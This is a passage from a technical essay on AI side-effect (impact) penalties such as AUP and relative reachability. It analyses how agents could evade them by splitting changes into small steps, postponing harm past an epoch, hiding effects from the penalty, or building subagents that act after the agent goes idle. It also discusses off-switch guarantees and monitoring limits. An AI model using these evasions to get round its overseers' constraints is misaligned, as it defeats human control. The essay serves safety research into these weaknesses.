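| x plus a fee of 0.01 per action | 1.01 | 1.1 | 2 |
| √x | 1 | 3.2 | 10 |

Squaring is the dangerous choice because statisticians and machine learning engineers do it by habit, since it makes the mathematics smoother and penalizes large errors most. If the penalty squares the change at each step, an agent can cut its total penalty to any fraction by splitting a change into enough steps. To prevent this, the penalty for two changes made together must never exceed the sum of the penalties for making them separately. The first, fourth and fifth rows meet this condition. AUP and relative reachability use the plain difference, at least before any rescaling.

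The third row is the reservoir again, with its rule that changes under two percent round down to zero. Dropping this allowance also causes a problem. If imprecise predictions add an error of about 0.001 to each of 10,000 actions, the absolute values add up to 10, even though the errors largely cancel and the agent may have changed nothing. The designer can ignore small differences and let the reservoir drain, or count them and penalize an agent heavily for noise. Applying the allowance to the total change since the start would avoid both problems, but it would mean returning to the initial inaction baseline.

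The argument rules out penalties that shrink as actions become finer, but not ones that grow. *Towards a New Impact Measure* reports that some readers wanted a penalty that stays the same however finely actions are divided, and leaves open whether this is necessary. A designer could get closer to this by judging the whole plan at once, but the post objects that the agent might then change plans partway through.

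Discounting can also reduce the total penalty for small steps. The 2018 formula adds up penalties without a discount, but a reinforcement learner usually discounts later penalties along with later rewards. With γ at 0.996, a change of size 1 spread evenly over a thousand steps incurs a total penalty of about 0.25, discounted to the first step. Spreading out the change often gains the agent nothing, because a reward that arrives along with the change is discounted just as much. It helps when the agent can collect the reward before making the change. For example, a factory agent that earns its reward on delivery could dump its waste afterwards, a thousandth at a time, and incur a quarter of the penalty for dumping it all at once.

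### Dividing by what the agent can already do

AUP as Turner and colleagues tested it has a further complication. They divide the penalty by a term called SCALE, the total attainable utility if the agent does nothing at this step. With one auxiliary reward function, the rescaled penalty for an action is

| attainable utility after the action − attainable utility after the no-op | ÷ attainable utility after the no-op

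The division makes the penalty measure proportional change, and proportional changes don't add up the way absolute ones do. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the agent makes its attainable utility 1,024 times larger or smaller, and that waiting would leave it unchanged.

| Change in attainable utility | In one step | In ten equal doublings or halvings | In very many tiny steps |
|---|---|---|---|
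| 1,024 times larger | 1,023 | 10 | about 6.9 |
| 1,024 times smaller | 0.999 | 5 | about 6.9 |

Each doubling incurs a penalty of 1, because the gain equals whatever the agent had before. Ten doublings add up to a penalty of 10, about a hundredth of the penalty for the single jump. Splitting a loss into steps instead raises the total penalty. Each halving incurs 0.5, so ten halvings add up to 5, while a single drop never incurs more than 1, however large it is. As the steps become smaller, both totals approach the natural logarithm of 1,024.

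So an agent that wants more power does best to gain it gradually, while one that is going to destroy options does best to destroy them all at once. The gradual gain is more worrying, because AUP counts gains in order to discourage agents from acquiring power.

The gridworld experiments were unlikely to reveal this. The random auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so with γ at 0.996 attainable utility can't exceed 250. It could grow 1,024-fold only if it started below 0.25. On a small board where a well-rewarded square is always a few moves away, attainable utility starts close to the maximum and can barely grow. An agent released into the world with few resources would have more room to increase it.

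Using a fixed unit of impact removes the problem. Turner and colleagues mention that a designer can divide by the penalty for some mild action, and the 2018 post does this with a device that makes one paperclip. The agent recalculates the impact of making the paperclip at every step and divides by the smallest nonzero value so far, so the unit cannot grow along with the agent. If the unit stays at 1 and attainable utility starts at 1, the penalties for the ten doublings add up to 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023, the same as the penalty for the single jump. The unit also remains a single action when the designer splits all other actions into smaller steps, so the triangle inequality still applies after dividing by the unit.

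### A correct sum is not a limit

Suppose the penalties add up perfectly. An agent makes paperclips, and each one earns a reward of 0.03 and incurs a penalty of 0.01, already multiplied by β. The agent gains 0.02 per paperclip, so it has no reason to stop. After a million paperclips, the penalties correctly total 10,000, but the rewards total 30,000.

The agent keeps making paperclips forever if β is less than three times its present value, and makes none if β is higher than that. Raising β doesn't lead to a moderate amount of production because the reward and penalty are the same at every step, and the formula doesn't take into account how much the agent has already done.

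Turner's answer in 2018 was to bound the other side. The task utility in the post is a score between 0 and 1 for the agent's whole history, so a millionth paperclip can't add as much as the first. The agent chooses plans by

score = task utility − (sum of penalties) ÷ (N × unit)

where the unit is the impact of making one paperclip and N is the impact budget, a whole number that the designer chooses. Doing nothing never scores below 0, and no plan has a task utility above 1. The agent will therefore never choose a plan whose penalties add up to more than N units.

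The post works through a small board on which the agent can knock over a bucket of paint or walk into a closet through a one-way door. It has four equally weighted auxiliary goals: having the next square painted, having it unpainted, being in the closet and being outside it. The budget N is 1 and the unit is 0.5. Spilling the paint makes one of the four goals unattainable, a penalty of 1/4, which becomes 1/2 after division by 0.5. The agent's task is to get paint on the floor, which is worth 1, so spilling it gives a net score of 1/2. Entering the closet makes two goals unattainable, so its penalty is 1, and it earns nothing. The agent therefore spills the paint and then stands still.

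The post proposes measuring each action's impact both immediately and at the end of the plan, then counting only the larger figure. An agent could therefore use most of the budget on immediate impact and most of it again on impact at the end of the plan, for a total of up to about twice the budget. Halving N corrects for this.

### Five presses planned, any number made

The budget limits what the agent plans but may not limit what it does. The post illustrates this with a button that carries a penalty of 0.1 per press and may yield a task utility of 0.5. The agent never makes a plan with more than five presses, but if it keeps being unlucky, it presses the button indefinitely.

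The post doesn't spell out the arithmetic, but the numbers fit a button that gives a reward of 0.5 once, if it works, and a penalty of 0.1 for each press. Five presses would then cancel the whole reward, so no plan would include a sixth. But if the agent presses once and nothing happens, it makes a new plan that leaves out the past penalty. Another press could again earn 0.5 for a penalty of 0.1, and this is still true after five failures or five hundred. The agent may eventually learn that the button is broken, but it would then stop because of what it had learned, not because it had used up a penalty budget.

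The remedy is to carry past penalties forward. The penalty for any plan that contains an action then includes the penalties for everything the agent has already done, as well as for what it is about to do.

| Failed presses so far | Score for one more press, past forgotten | Score for one more press, past counted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0 |
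| 5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

The scores assume that the next press will certainly work, which is the most favourable case for pressing. Doing nothing scores 0, so the agent does not press a sixth time. More generally, the limit that applied to each plan now applies to all the agent's actions taken together. Since no task utility exceeds 1, an agent whose past penalties exceed N units will score every further action below doing nothing.

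This works only because the agent subtracts past penalties from every option except a plan to do nothing from now on. If it subtracted them from that plan too, they would cancel out of the comparison and change no decision.

The exception can make an agent stop a job halfway. Suppose a job has two stages, each with a penalty of 0.3. Completing the first stage gives a task utility of 0.5, and completing both gives 0.9. At first, the whole job scores 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and the first stage alone scores 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so the agent sets out to complete both. After the first stage, continuing still scores 0.3, but stopping now scores 0.5 because the first stage's penalty no longer counts if the agent stops, so it stops.

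The post includes a theorem that the agent's evaluation of a plan doesn't change over time, but the proof omits the case where only no-ops remain. Stopping early is usually the safer error, but not if the first stage was lighting a burner.

### How fast to raise the budget

The post recommends that whoever chooses the budget N start with a very small value, raise it slowly and stop as soon as the agent is useful. But nobody knows in advance which plans a budget of N + 1 will permit. Turner also concedes to Abram Demski, a fellow alignment researcher, that greedy people will be tempted to keep raising N.

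Turner later worked out how large the increases can be. *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (TurnTrout, 2020) compares two ways of using an impact allowance R. Under a hard cap, the agent picks the highest-utility plan whose impact is at most R. Under a scaled penalty, it picks the plan that maximizes utility − impact ÷ R.

Suppose one plan has utility 0.90 and impact 1, and another has utility 0.91 and impact 9. If R is 10, an agent under the hard cap chooses the second, since impact below the cap is not penalized. Under the scaled penalty, the first plan scores 0.80 and the second 0.01.

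As R rises, a plan with more utility and more impact overtakes a milder one at a definite point:

R = (difference in impact) ÷ (difference in utility)

Suppose a reasonable plan has utility 0.6 and impact 1, and a catastrophic one has utility 1 and impact 10. Under the scaled penalty, the reasonable plan becomes better than doing nothing at R = 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The catastrophic plan becomes better than the reasonable one at R = 9/0.4 = 22.5, so the designer has a wide range in which to stop. Under a hard cap, the two plans become available at 1 and 10, so the range is somewhat narrower.

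TurnTrout proves a general version that doesn't require a list of all plans. If every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ in utility by at least 0.3, then the R at which a catastrophe can first become optimal is at least 10 × 0.3 = 3 times the R by which some reasonable plan has become optimal. A designer who starts low enough and doubles R each time will therefore get a reasonable plan before R is high enough for a catastrophe. The theorem gives only a ratio, not a starting value for R. TurnTrout suggests starting at the impact of one paperclip.

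A commenter, Donald Hobson, preferred the hard cap, giving the example of a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which no scaled penalty would stop. The reply was that utility lies between 0 and 1. That answers the example, but only because utility is bounded. An ordinary reinforcement learner adds up rewards for as long as it runs. Discounting limits the total to 250 for a reward of up to 1 per step with γ at 0.996, but it also discounts the penalties, which reduces the penalty for slow changes.

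The theorem also concerns the total impact of each complete plan. An agent that finishes one reasonable job and then starts another has made two plans, and neither comes near the impact of a catastrophe, but the combined impact of ten such jobs may reach that level. The gap protects against this only if the agent carries its past penalties from one job to the next and the penalties are summed correctly. With squared differences, a catastrophe reached in small steps could have less measured impact than a reasonable plan carried out in one step.

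### Budgets that start again

The 2018 design divides time into epochs. The post's suggested length is something like a hundred years, much longer than anyone wants the agent to plan ahead. Penalties accumulate within an epoch and reset to zero at the start of the next.

The limit is N units per epoch, so an agent that runs for many epochs can have many times that impact. If an epoch lasted a day and the budget allowed the agent to drain a hundredth of the reservoir, then after ninety days the reservoir would be nine tenths empty and the agent would never have exceeded its budget. This is the same problem as with small steps, except that the impact adds up over days instead of actions. Long epochs make it less urgent, and a budget that never resets would remove it, but then the agent would eventually have to stop working for good.

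The end of an epoch also causes a problem. The triangle inequality needs a common end date, so as the agent nears that date, its predictions cover less of what follows each action. In one of the post's gridworlds, the agent has to reach a goal without running over a dog. Stepping into the dog's path is penalized even if the agent plans to keep walking, because it would collide with the dog if it then did nothing. The AUP agent waited until near the end of its plan, when it could cross without penalty because the prediction stopped before the dog arrived.

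In this case the plan was harmless and the penalty was already too strict, but a harmful plan could exploit the same gap. One way to cheat the measure, which the post calls "impact shunting", is to use some mechanism that holds an effect back until the epoch is over. The immediate part of the penalty still covers a sudden gain in resources late in an epoch, but according to the post, it might miss delayed effects.

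Turner tentatively suggests that people could commit to shutting down any agent that starts acting again after a long idle period. Shutdown changes what an agent can attain, so an AUP agent would avoid behaviour that makes shutdown more likely. Turner asks how far one can trust this reasoning but doesn't answer. Moving the epoch forward with the agent, so that the end is always equally far away, seems to make the agent's preferences inconsistent over time. It would also bring back the moving end dates that let the ten valves go unpenalized.

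How far away the end date should be is a separate problem, since a distant one demands predictions that no model can make.

### A guarantee over many rounds

By 2025, a formal result covered an AUP penalty over many steps. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* extends its proof for the one-round off-switch game to a game of T rounds. The assistant's reward in each round is a weighted sum of five scores. In order of priority, the scores reward waiting for human approval, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having low impact and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that, in a single round, no gain on the task can outweigh even the smallest nonzero impact penalty.

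This changes the question. Turner's budget allows some impact and limits the total. In the 2025 design, any impact penalty at all counts as a failure, just as a lie does, and the theorem limits the probability that a failure occurs in any of the T rounds:

probability of failure ≤ ε · C · ( 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹ )

Here ε combines the errors in the learned scores with the planner's errors, and C depends on how far apart the weights are. If its assumptions hold, the theorem also limits accumulated impact, because it implies a bound on the expected sum of the penalties, though it doesn't state that bound directly. The penalty in each round is at most 1, so the expected total is no larger than the sum of the probabilities of failure in each round. The proof shows that this sum is also below the right side of the formula.

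These conditions are hard to meet, especially over many rounds. The sum in the brackets grows exponentially with the number of rounds, because an agent that discounts later rounds has less to lose by misbehaving in them. With γ at 0.3, the sum is about 73,000 for ten rounds and 12 billion for twenty. To keep the probability of failure below one percent over ten rounds, ε · C would have to be less than about 0.00000014.

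The discount factor must also be low enough that the immediate penalty for a violation outweighs anything the agent could gain from it in all later rounds combined. According to the paper, this is possible when γ is below 1/3 if the smallest nonzero impact penalty is 1, the largest value it can have. If the smallest penalty is 0.1, the limit falls to about 0.05.

Even these limits appear too high. If w is the weight on low impact and c is the smallest nonzero penalty, a violation lowers the reward by at most c·w in the round where it happens. The paper bounds the possible gain in later rounds by 2·M·γ/(1 − γ), where M is the largest reward in one round. M includes w and the weights on approval, the switch and the truth, each of which must be larger than w, so M is more than 4w. This loss can exceed the gain only if c is greater than 8γ/(1 − γ), so γ must be below c/(8 + c), which is 1/9 when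 c is 1 and about 0.012 when c is 0.1. The printed limit follows if M includes only w.

An agent with γ at 0.012 gives the next round about one percent of the weight of the present one. The smaller the side effects the penalty must rule out, the less the agent can plan ahead, and small side effects are the ones that accumulate. For larger values of γ, the paper uses clipping, which caps the reward in each round. If the cap is the same in every round, the proof still fails once γ reaches 1/2, because a cap of M limits the loss from a violation to 2M, and the bound on later gains is then at least 2M too.

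The proof also assumes that there is a smallest nonzero penalty. That is reasonable if the penalty can have only a few values, as with a switch that either works or doesn't. But the paper's penalty compares the assistant's beliefs before and after a round, and beliefs can shift by any amount. A designer could round small shifts down to zero, but the same allowance let the reservoir drain.

The paper also models gradual loss of human control as a meter that runs from 0 to 1. Each action adds an amount that reflects its risk, plus random noise. If no action raises the meter on average, the probability that it passes a level λ within T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/2T). For λ = 0.9, this is 0.96 after ten rounds and 0.996 after a hundred, so the bound permits a loss of control in almost every run. The bound also depends on no action raising the meter on average, a condition that the definition of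 failure doesn't include. An assistant can wait for approval, tell the truth and incur no impact penalty while its approved actions still raise the meter.

All of this applies to a fixed number of rounds. For an agent that runs without a time limit and that an attacker may have modified, the paper proves that no general procedure can decide whether it will ever break the rules.

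## Effects carried out later by something the agent built

Under the stepwise baseline, an agent that does nothing incurs no penalty. It could therefore build a machine, which Armstrong calls a subagent, then stop acting and let the machine finish the job. In *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015), Armstrong described subagents as a difficulty for off-switches, since turning off an AI achieves little if its subagents are still running. In 2020 Armstrong made a similar argument against impact penalties in a series of posts collected in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*.

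### A robot that stops moving

In the first example, from *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (2020), a robot stands at one end of a very long corridor. Its task is to get any robot onto a blue button at the other end. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, and a robot that steps on one can jump anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful. The penalty is AUP with one auxiliary goal, which is to stand on a red button that only a teleporting robot can reach.

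If the nearest teleporter is k moves away, the robot's attainable utility for the red button is γᵏ⁺¹, because it needs one more move to jump. The robot starts two moves away, so with γ at 0.99 its attainable utility is 0.970. A step closer raises this to 0.980, and a step back lowers it to 0.961. If β is high enough, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from a teleporter, and the penalty works as intended.

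Now suppose the parts of a second robot lie within reach. The first robot assembles them without getting any closer to a teleporter, then stops for good. The second robot, a subagent of the first, walks to the teleporter and uses it to reach the blue button. The first robot has completed its task without penalty, even though the robot it built can go anywhere.

Once the subagent is running, the penalty is zero under every deviation measure, because the agent did nothing in its last step and the actual and baseline states are therefore identical. As *stepwise inaction and non indexical impact measures* points out, this holds even for a penalty on billions of features. The proof assumes a deterministic environment. In a stochastic environment, the two states can differ by chance, and the penalty then partly measures noise.

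Building the subagent without incurring a penalty takes more care. Attainable utility is calculated as if the agent pursued an auxiliary goal, so the subagent only has to avoid affecting that hypothetical future. In Armstrong's method, the agent programs the subagent to take itself apart if the agent starts pursuing an auxiliary goal on the next turn, and otherwise to do whatever best serves the task. The agent's attainable utility is then the same as if it had built nothing. Adding more auxiliary goals wouldn't help, because each one is evaluated in its own hypothetical future, and the subagent takes itself apart in all of them.

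Armstrong proves this for a subagent that the agent can build in a single action and that can tell what the agent is pursuing. Real construction takes many steps, and each step would have to leave attainable utility unchanged. In the gridworlds, the robot does this by writing the program first, hard-wiring it, and attaching the legs last, because being able to reprogram a nearly finished subagent would count as extra ability. Armstrong has no proof for richer settings, but argues that a capable agent has many ways to satisfy such constraints, and that the penalty for building doesn't have to be zero, only lower than the penalty for doing the task directly.

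Turner called this the main open challenge left in impact measurement, but pointed out that the example implicitly expands what the robot can do by letting it write arbitrary programs and give orders. The five levels that Turner and colleagues used in their tests contained nothing to build, so they can't show whether an AUP agent would build a subagent. Armstrong worked out his examples on paper, without a trained agent.

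### What the rollout charges for

Krakovna replied that the stepwise baseline without rollouts is the wrong version to criticize. It misses every delayed effect, as the vase on the belt shows, so the failure is not specific to subagents. With rollouts, the agent is penalized at the step where it creates the subagent for whatever the subagent is predicted to do.

According to Krakovna, Armstrong's robot still escapes the penalty because the auxiliary reward is only for the robot itself pressing the red button, and because the subagent never presses it. If a press by anyone counted, and the subagent did press the button, the rollout would include the press and the robot would be penalized for building the subagent. An agent can therefore build a subagent without penalty only if the subagent achieves none of the auxiliary rewards, and a designer can choose rewards that any subagent would achieve.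 Krakovna's example is a reward for reaching any state except the one before the subagent existed. A static world stays in that state if the agent waits without building anything, but leaves it if the agent builds a subagent.

Armstrong objected that this requires a general definition of a subagent, which may be impossible to give. Krakovna answered that the designer only has to recognize the starting state. That is correct, but a reward for leaving the starting state achieves little when the penalty measures attainable utility. Suppose the agent gets a one-time reward of 1 for leaving. It could leave by itself in one move, so its attainable utility is already 0.99, and building a subagent raises it to 1. Moving a chair would incur the same penalty of 0.01. If the agent has already moved a chair, building the subagent adds no further penalty. Rewards tied to things people care about, such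 as intact vases, would produce a larger penalty, but only for subagents that affect those things.

### Behaving well only in the prediction

A rollout is also misleading if the subagent behaves differently in the prediction than in reality. This can happen when the rollout assumes a default policy other than the no-op. Suppose a household robot's rollouts assume that it will switch off whatever is on and then stop. The robot could build a subagent that behaves well while the robot is switching things off, but acts without restriction if the robot stands still instead. Every prediction shows the good behaviour. The robot then stands still, which keeps its later penalties at zero and removes the restriction on the subagent.

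When the rollout assumes no-ops and the agent really does nothing, the subagent can't tell the rollout from reality. A reader pointed this out, and Armstrong corrected the argument. A designer who wants another default policy can also keep the subagent from telling them apart by using that policy for both the baseline step and the rollout. The agent then has to follow the policy to keep its later penalties at zero.

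In the comments on *(In)action rollouts*, Armstrong suggests that the agent could tell the subagent which case it is in by taking some action that itself has only a tiny effect. But the signal is an action too, so the agent is penalized for whatever the subagent would do after receiving it. To avoid that, the agent might signal at every step and program the subagent to put everything right as soon as the signals stop. The subagent then couldn't do anything irreversible that affects the auxiliary goals, but it could still become more powerful as long as it kept the agent's own abilities unchanged.

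### One early penalty instead of many

In Armstrong's main reply, the agent does nothing after creating the subagent, so an inaction rollout from that step describes what will really happen. The penalty compares this with a world in which the agent stopped one step earlier. In effect, the rollouts turn the stepwise baseline into an initial inaction baseline that starts when the agent creates the subagent. Krakovna accepted this description. The argument doesn't need a subagent that behaves differently when the agent is really idle.

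Krakovna and Armstrong also agreed that the penalty for building a subagent has to be compared with the penalty for doing the task another way. Krakovna had wanted to show only that building a subagent incurs some penalty. Armstrong thinks this penalty may be smaller than that for almost anything else useful, because the agent is penalized only once and an intelligent subagent can adjust the auxiliary values much more finely than an ordinary action could.

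Krakovna used the winding road to give another reason why building something to act later might incur a smaller penalty. Suppose a road has 50 bends, ten steps apart, and the car crashes at any bend where nobody steers. The penalty counts gains as well as losses and compares the two futures after nine no-ops. Steering at each bend incurs a penalty of 1 because it saves the car from being wrecked, so the drive incurs 50 in total. If the agent instead builds an autopilot just before the first bend, it incurs a penalty of 1 and nothing afterwards. The formula therefore gives the agent a reason to delegate the driving even if it drives perfectly well itself. Krakovna regarded this as a general fault of inaction rollouts that still needed fixing.

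### Changes in the world and changes in ability

The deviation measure matters here as well as the baseline. Armstrong calls AUP and relative reachability indexical because they measure what one particular agent could do. The long list of features that Armstrong and Levinstein proposed isn't indexical. A change in air pressure in Dhaka, for example, counts the same whether the agent or a subagent caused it. The initial inaction baseline doesn't depend on anything the agent has done, so it follows from the definitions that a penalty combining it with such a list fully covers a subagent's effects on the listed features, but no others.

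Penalties on ability constrain a subagent only partly. Suppose the auxiliary goal is to have any robot press a red button eight squares away, and the shortest route to the blue button passes right beside the red one. If the robot takes that route, its attainable utility for the red button rises from 0.92 to 0.99, and it incurs a penalty. If it stays put and sends a subagent, its attainable utility remains 0.92, because it can't make the subagent turn aside. Sending the subagent over the red button would still incur a penalty, because the robot's attainable utility would rise as the subagent approached and the robot had only to wait for the press. The penalty therefore discourages the robot from becoming more able to press the red button, but the subagent only has to avoid pressing it.

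This works only if the agent gives up some control over the subagent. If the subagent obeyed a shout of "go south!", the robot could get the red button pressed, and its attainable utility would rise as before. A designer might want to also count everything the subagent could do, but would then have to define a subagent. Armstrong imagines a boulder rolling past the red button. Asking what would happen if the boulder decided to turn makes little sense, and a subagent with a fixed program is not obviously different.

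Losses of ability are harder to disguise than gains. If the robot has to give its own legs to the subagent, it can no longer reach the red button, so a measure that counts losses penalizes it unless the subagent will go there on request. Armstrong proves more generally that two agents that both work for a goal can do at least as well as one that works for it while the other follows a fixed program. So if the agent on its own has lost little ability, the pair has lost no more. This inequality does not limit how much the pair has gained.

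The table shows whether a subagent, once built, lets the agent escape the penalty.

| What the penalty measures | Stepwise baseline, no rollouts | Initial inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the world | Yes | No |
| Losses of ability, as in relative reachability | Yes | No |
| Gains and losses of ability, as in AUP | Yes | Mostly |

The verdicts in the last column come from *Subagents and impact measures*, Armstrong's summary of the series. Armstrong concludes that subagents largely defeat the purpose of AUP, which was to limit an agent's power, but not the purpose of relative reachability, which was to keep states within reach.

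Naiff and Goel are more doubtful about relative reachability. A powerful enough agent can change a great deal and still reach every state it could reach before, so anything that lets the agent gain power indirectly weakens the measure. They expect power to weaken a penalty on features less. They also note that an agent could get the same result by persuading a person to act for it instead of building something.

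### Harm timed for after the measured period

Something the agent built can also cause harm after the period that the penalty covers. Turner's 2018 design predicts what will happen up to the end of an epoch, then estimates how well the agent could pursue various goals over a further period. It doesn't count harm that occurs after that further period, and it may not count harm within it if the agent could still prevent that harm when the epoch ends, as with the vase on the belt.

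The agent's task ends with the epoch, so it gains nothing from work a subagent does later, but it can gain by postponing harm it would otherwise have to avoid. For example, a factory agent might seal its waste in drums that start leaking in the next epoch, if that is cheaper than treating the waste.

Turner listed postponement among several tricks for getting around AUP. Another, which Daniel Demski had suggested, is to use a device that detects which goal the agent is pursuing and shows the agent observations that keep its attainable utility the same. Armstrong's subagents work in much the same way.

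Turner's proposed defence, called intent verification, checks what each action contributes to the task. It takes the highest task score the agent could still reach by the end of the epoch, with impact ignored, and requires that

attainable task score after the action > attainable task score after the no-op

An action that fails the check incurs a penalty of 1.01. Task scores never exceed 1, so the agent never takes such an action. Turner reasons that an agent working on its task doesn't need steps that fail to advance the task, whereas any trick for lowering the penalty should include at least one such step. Lining the drums with a material that lasts exactly until the epoch ends would fail the check, because the lining produces no extra goods.

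The check relies on actions being small. If a single action is as large as going to the store and buying food, the agent could hide a trick inside it. For such cases, Turner would let the agent choose only between doing nothing and the action that would best serve the task if impact were ignored. The agent would then follow the unrestricted plan until the next step's penalty was too large.

Armstrong doubted that the check can distinguish a trick from ordinary caution. A robot fetching coffee may have to step around a baby, which brings it no closer to the coffee. Turner replied that hitting the baby might get the robot switched off, so avoiding it does serve the task, and that a gentle plan can pass because the check compares each step with doing nothing rather than with the best possible step. Armstrong answered that if the robot would be switched off, going around the baby is simply the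 best plan. But if nobody would switch it off, a small enough sideways step still fails the check.

Another reader noticed that the check can make an agent wait. If a plan would work equally well later, starting now doesn't raise the attainable score, so the first step fails the check. In a deterministic world that it fully understands, the agent would begin at the last possible moment. Turner agreed but didn't expect such conditions to be common. Where they hold, the agent would act when its predictions cover the least time.

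The check may not stop Armstrong's subagents either. If the agent builds a machine that does the task better than the agent could alone, the attainable task score rises and the action passes the check. The only part of the machine's program that doesn't help with the task is the part that protects the agent's auxiliary abilities, and the agent could write that part in the same action as the rest. Turner left open whether the check is sufficient and reported no experiment with it.

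### Using the task as the auxiliary goal

In 2018 Turner had expected AUP to treat building a powerful successor much like becoming one. In February 2020, after Armstrong's examples, Turner proposed a revised formula. It replaces the separate auxiliary goals with the task's own reward function and counts only gains:

penalty = λ · max( V(after the action) − V(after the no-op), 0 ) ÷ (loss from one no-op)

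V is the attainable utility for the task, and the last term is how much the agent loses by doing nothing for one step instead of acting as well as possible. Dividing by that loss keeps the penalty from shrinking as the agent becomes more powerful.

Armstrong's subagent kept the agent's auxiliary abilities steady while the agent's ability to do its task rose sharply. This is impossible if the auxiliary ability being measured is the ability to do the task. Turner also proves that an agent can never earn more reward after penalties are subtracted than it could without them, so limiting V, the reward attainable without penalties, also limits what the penalized agent can achieve.

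Turner tried the formula on Correction, the off-switch level. The agent disabled the switch only at penalty weights up to 0.125, whereas AUP without rollouts had done so at weights up to 1. The agent can't build anything in this level, so the result doesn't show how the formula handles subagents.

A reader called Ofer found a remaining gap, which Armstrong then explained in detail. Doing nothing still incurs no penalty, so the agent only has to keep V from rising faster than it would during a pause. Suppose the subagent is due to be finished at step 5. If the agent finishes it on time, the subagent's program holds both robots back for one step, and the subagent starts work at step 7. If the agent pauses once and finishes it at step 6, the program skips the delay, and the subagent still starts work at step 7. At every step, the attainable reward is the same whether the agent carries on or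 pauses, so building the subagent incurs no penalty.

Armstrong argued more generally that an agent able to restrict its own future actions can lower its measured ability without giving up anything it meant to do, and that a subagent is only a convenient way of doing this. Turner largely agreed, but expected a better design to solve the problem, as had happened with earlier objections. Turner also acknowledged that this problem had survived every other improvement, and took that as weak evidence that it is harder than the others.

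More recently, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* extended AUP with a penalty on changes in the assistant's beliefs about features of the state, rather than changes in attainable utility. The assistant would therefore be penalized for a subagent's work in whichever round it learned of that work, even if it had done nothing in that round. It would also be penalized for changes that neither of them caused, which is the same fault that the starting-state baseline has.

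*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur, but what the guarantees cover depends on the scoring function. If the function scores the agent's own abilities, a subagent could do harm without changing the score, and the guarantees would still hold. A function that scores predicted outcomes would include the subagent's effects up to the end of the prediction period.

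## How far ahead a penalty can afford to look

The evaluation horizon is the number of future steps that a penalty takes into account. A longer horizon captures side effects that take more steps to appear, such as those involving slow conveyor belts, delayed floods or subagents that act later. It also increases the computation needed for each penalty and, in some environments, makes the penalty worse at distinguishing harmful actions from harmless ones.

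### Cutting off or fading out

A hard cutoff, such as the fixed period in Chen's toll for software agents, excludes every harm that arrives after it. Discounting has no cutoff and weights a harm that arrives after k steps by γᵏ, but the choice of γ still determines how far ahead the penalty reaches.

| γ | Delay that halves the weight | Weight after 100 steps | Weight after 500 steps | Steps that carry 99% of the total weight |
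|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 23 | 0.05 | below 0.000001 | 152 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.37 | 0.007 | 459 |
| 0.996 | 173 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 1,149 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 4,603 |

The last column shows how much prediction discounting requires. In a small deterministic world, a program can use a recursion to compute the discounted penalty without a cutoff. Anywhere else it has to end the rollout at some point, and at γ = 0.996 it needs more than a thousand steps to capture nearly all of the weight. A discounted penalty therefore usually has a cutoff in practice too.

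How far ahead a penalty looks depends as much on the length of a time step as on γ. When γ is 0.996, a harm 173 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one. That is 17 seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second and nearly six months for an agent that acts once a day. A designer who makes the robot act more often without adjusting γ accidentally shortens the horizon in real time.

### What the 2019 study found

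AUP with rollouts has two horizons. The first is the number of no-ops in the rollout, and the second is set by a separate discount factor, used to calculate attainable utility from the predicted state. The length of the rollout did not affect Turner and colleagues' 2019 results, as long as it covered the relevant events.

In Options, the level where the agent should not push a crate into a corner, a low discount factor γ led to a substantial penalty for merely moving about. A reward k steps away is worth γᵏ, so one step towards or away from it changes its value by a fraction of roughly 1 − γ. That is 50 percent at γ = 0.5, 3 percent at 0.97 and 0.4 percent at 0.996. A longer horizon therefore makes the penalty for walking very small, while permanently losing access to something still removes almost all of its value.

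Performance peaked at a γ of about 0.996 and fell as γ approached 1, because the agent needed more samples to learn the attainable utilities. With γ near 1, the estimate for each state depends on estimates for states long after it, which the agent has to get right first. The best value in this study therefore partly reflects how much training the agent had, and is weak evidence of how far ahead the harm lay.

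### Modelling a world where the agent does nothing

A rollout needs only a model of what follows from no-ops, whereas comparing whole plans requires a model of everything the agent might do.

Researchers have mostly given the agent a perfect model of its environment. In their 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tested an agent that instead remembered what had happened whenever it did nothing, and assumed that nothing would change in states where it had not yet tried this. The results were similar to those with an exact model. But only one of their five levels changes without the agent acting, and the assumption is wrong for any slow process that the agent has not observed while doing nothing. Delayed harm comes from slow processes of this kind.

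Outside a simulation, it is also unclear what the model should predict. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna called this a possible obstacle to using such penalties in realistic environments, because "doing nothing" has no clear definition there. The 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues gives the no-op the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. If a robot arm with an electric gripper is holding the vase, switching it off might make it drop the vase, whereas holding still would keep the vase safe.

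Errors compound as the rollout gets longer. Suppose a model predicts each step correctly 99 percent of the time, and one wrong step makes every later step wrong. The prediction is still right after 9 steps in 91 percent of cases, after 69 steps in half of them, and after 250 steps in 8 percent. The penalty is distorted less than the prediction, because the two futures being compared come from the same model. A rainstorm the model fails to predict is missing from both, so that error cancels out. But if the error concerns the effects of the action, it remains in the penalty. For example, if the model represents a moving belt as stationary, only the future with the vase on the belt is wrong, and a longer rollout will never show the vase falling.

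### A person who breaks the vase one time in ten

Random events cause problems even when the model is perfect. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, a person walks into a room where the agent is standing idle and knocks over a vase 10 percent of the time. The agent should not interfere in those cases, and it should not break the vase itself in the other 90 percent.

Suppose the penalty compares what actually happened with the average of all idle futures. An intact vase counts as 1 and a broken one as 0, so the average is 0.9. If gains count as well as losses, the expected penalties are these:

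| What the agent does | Compared with the average idle future | Compared with the idle future under the same chance events |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.18 | 0 |
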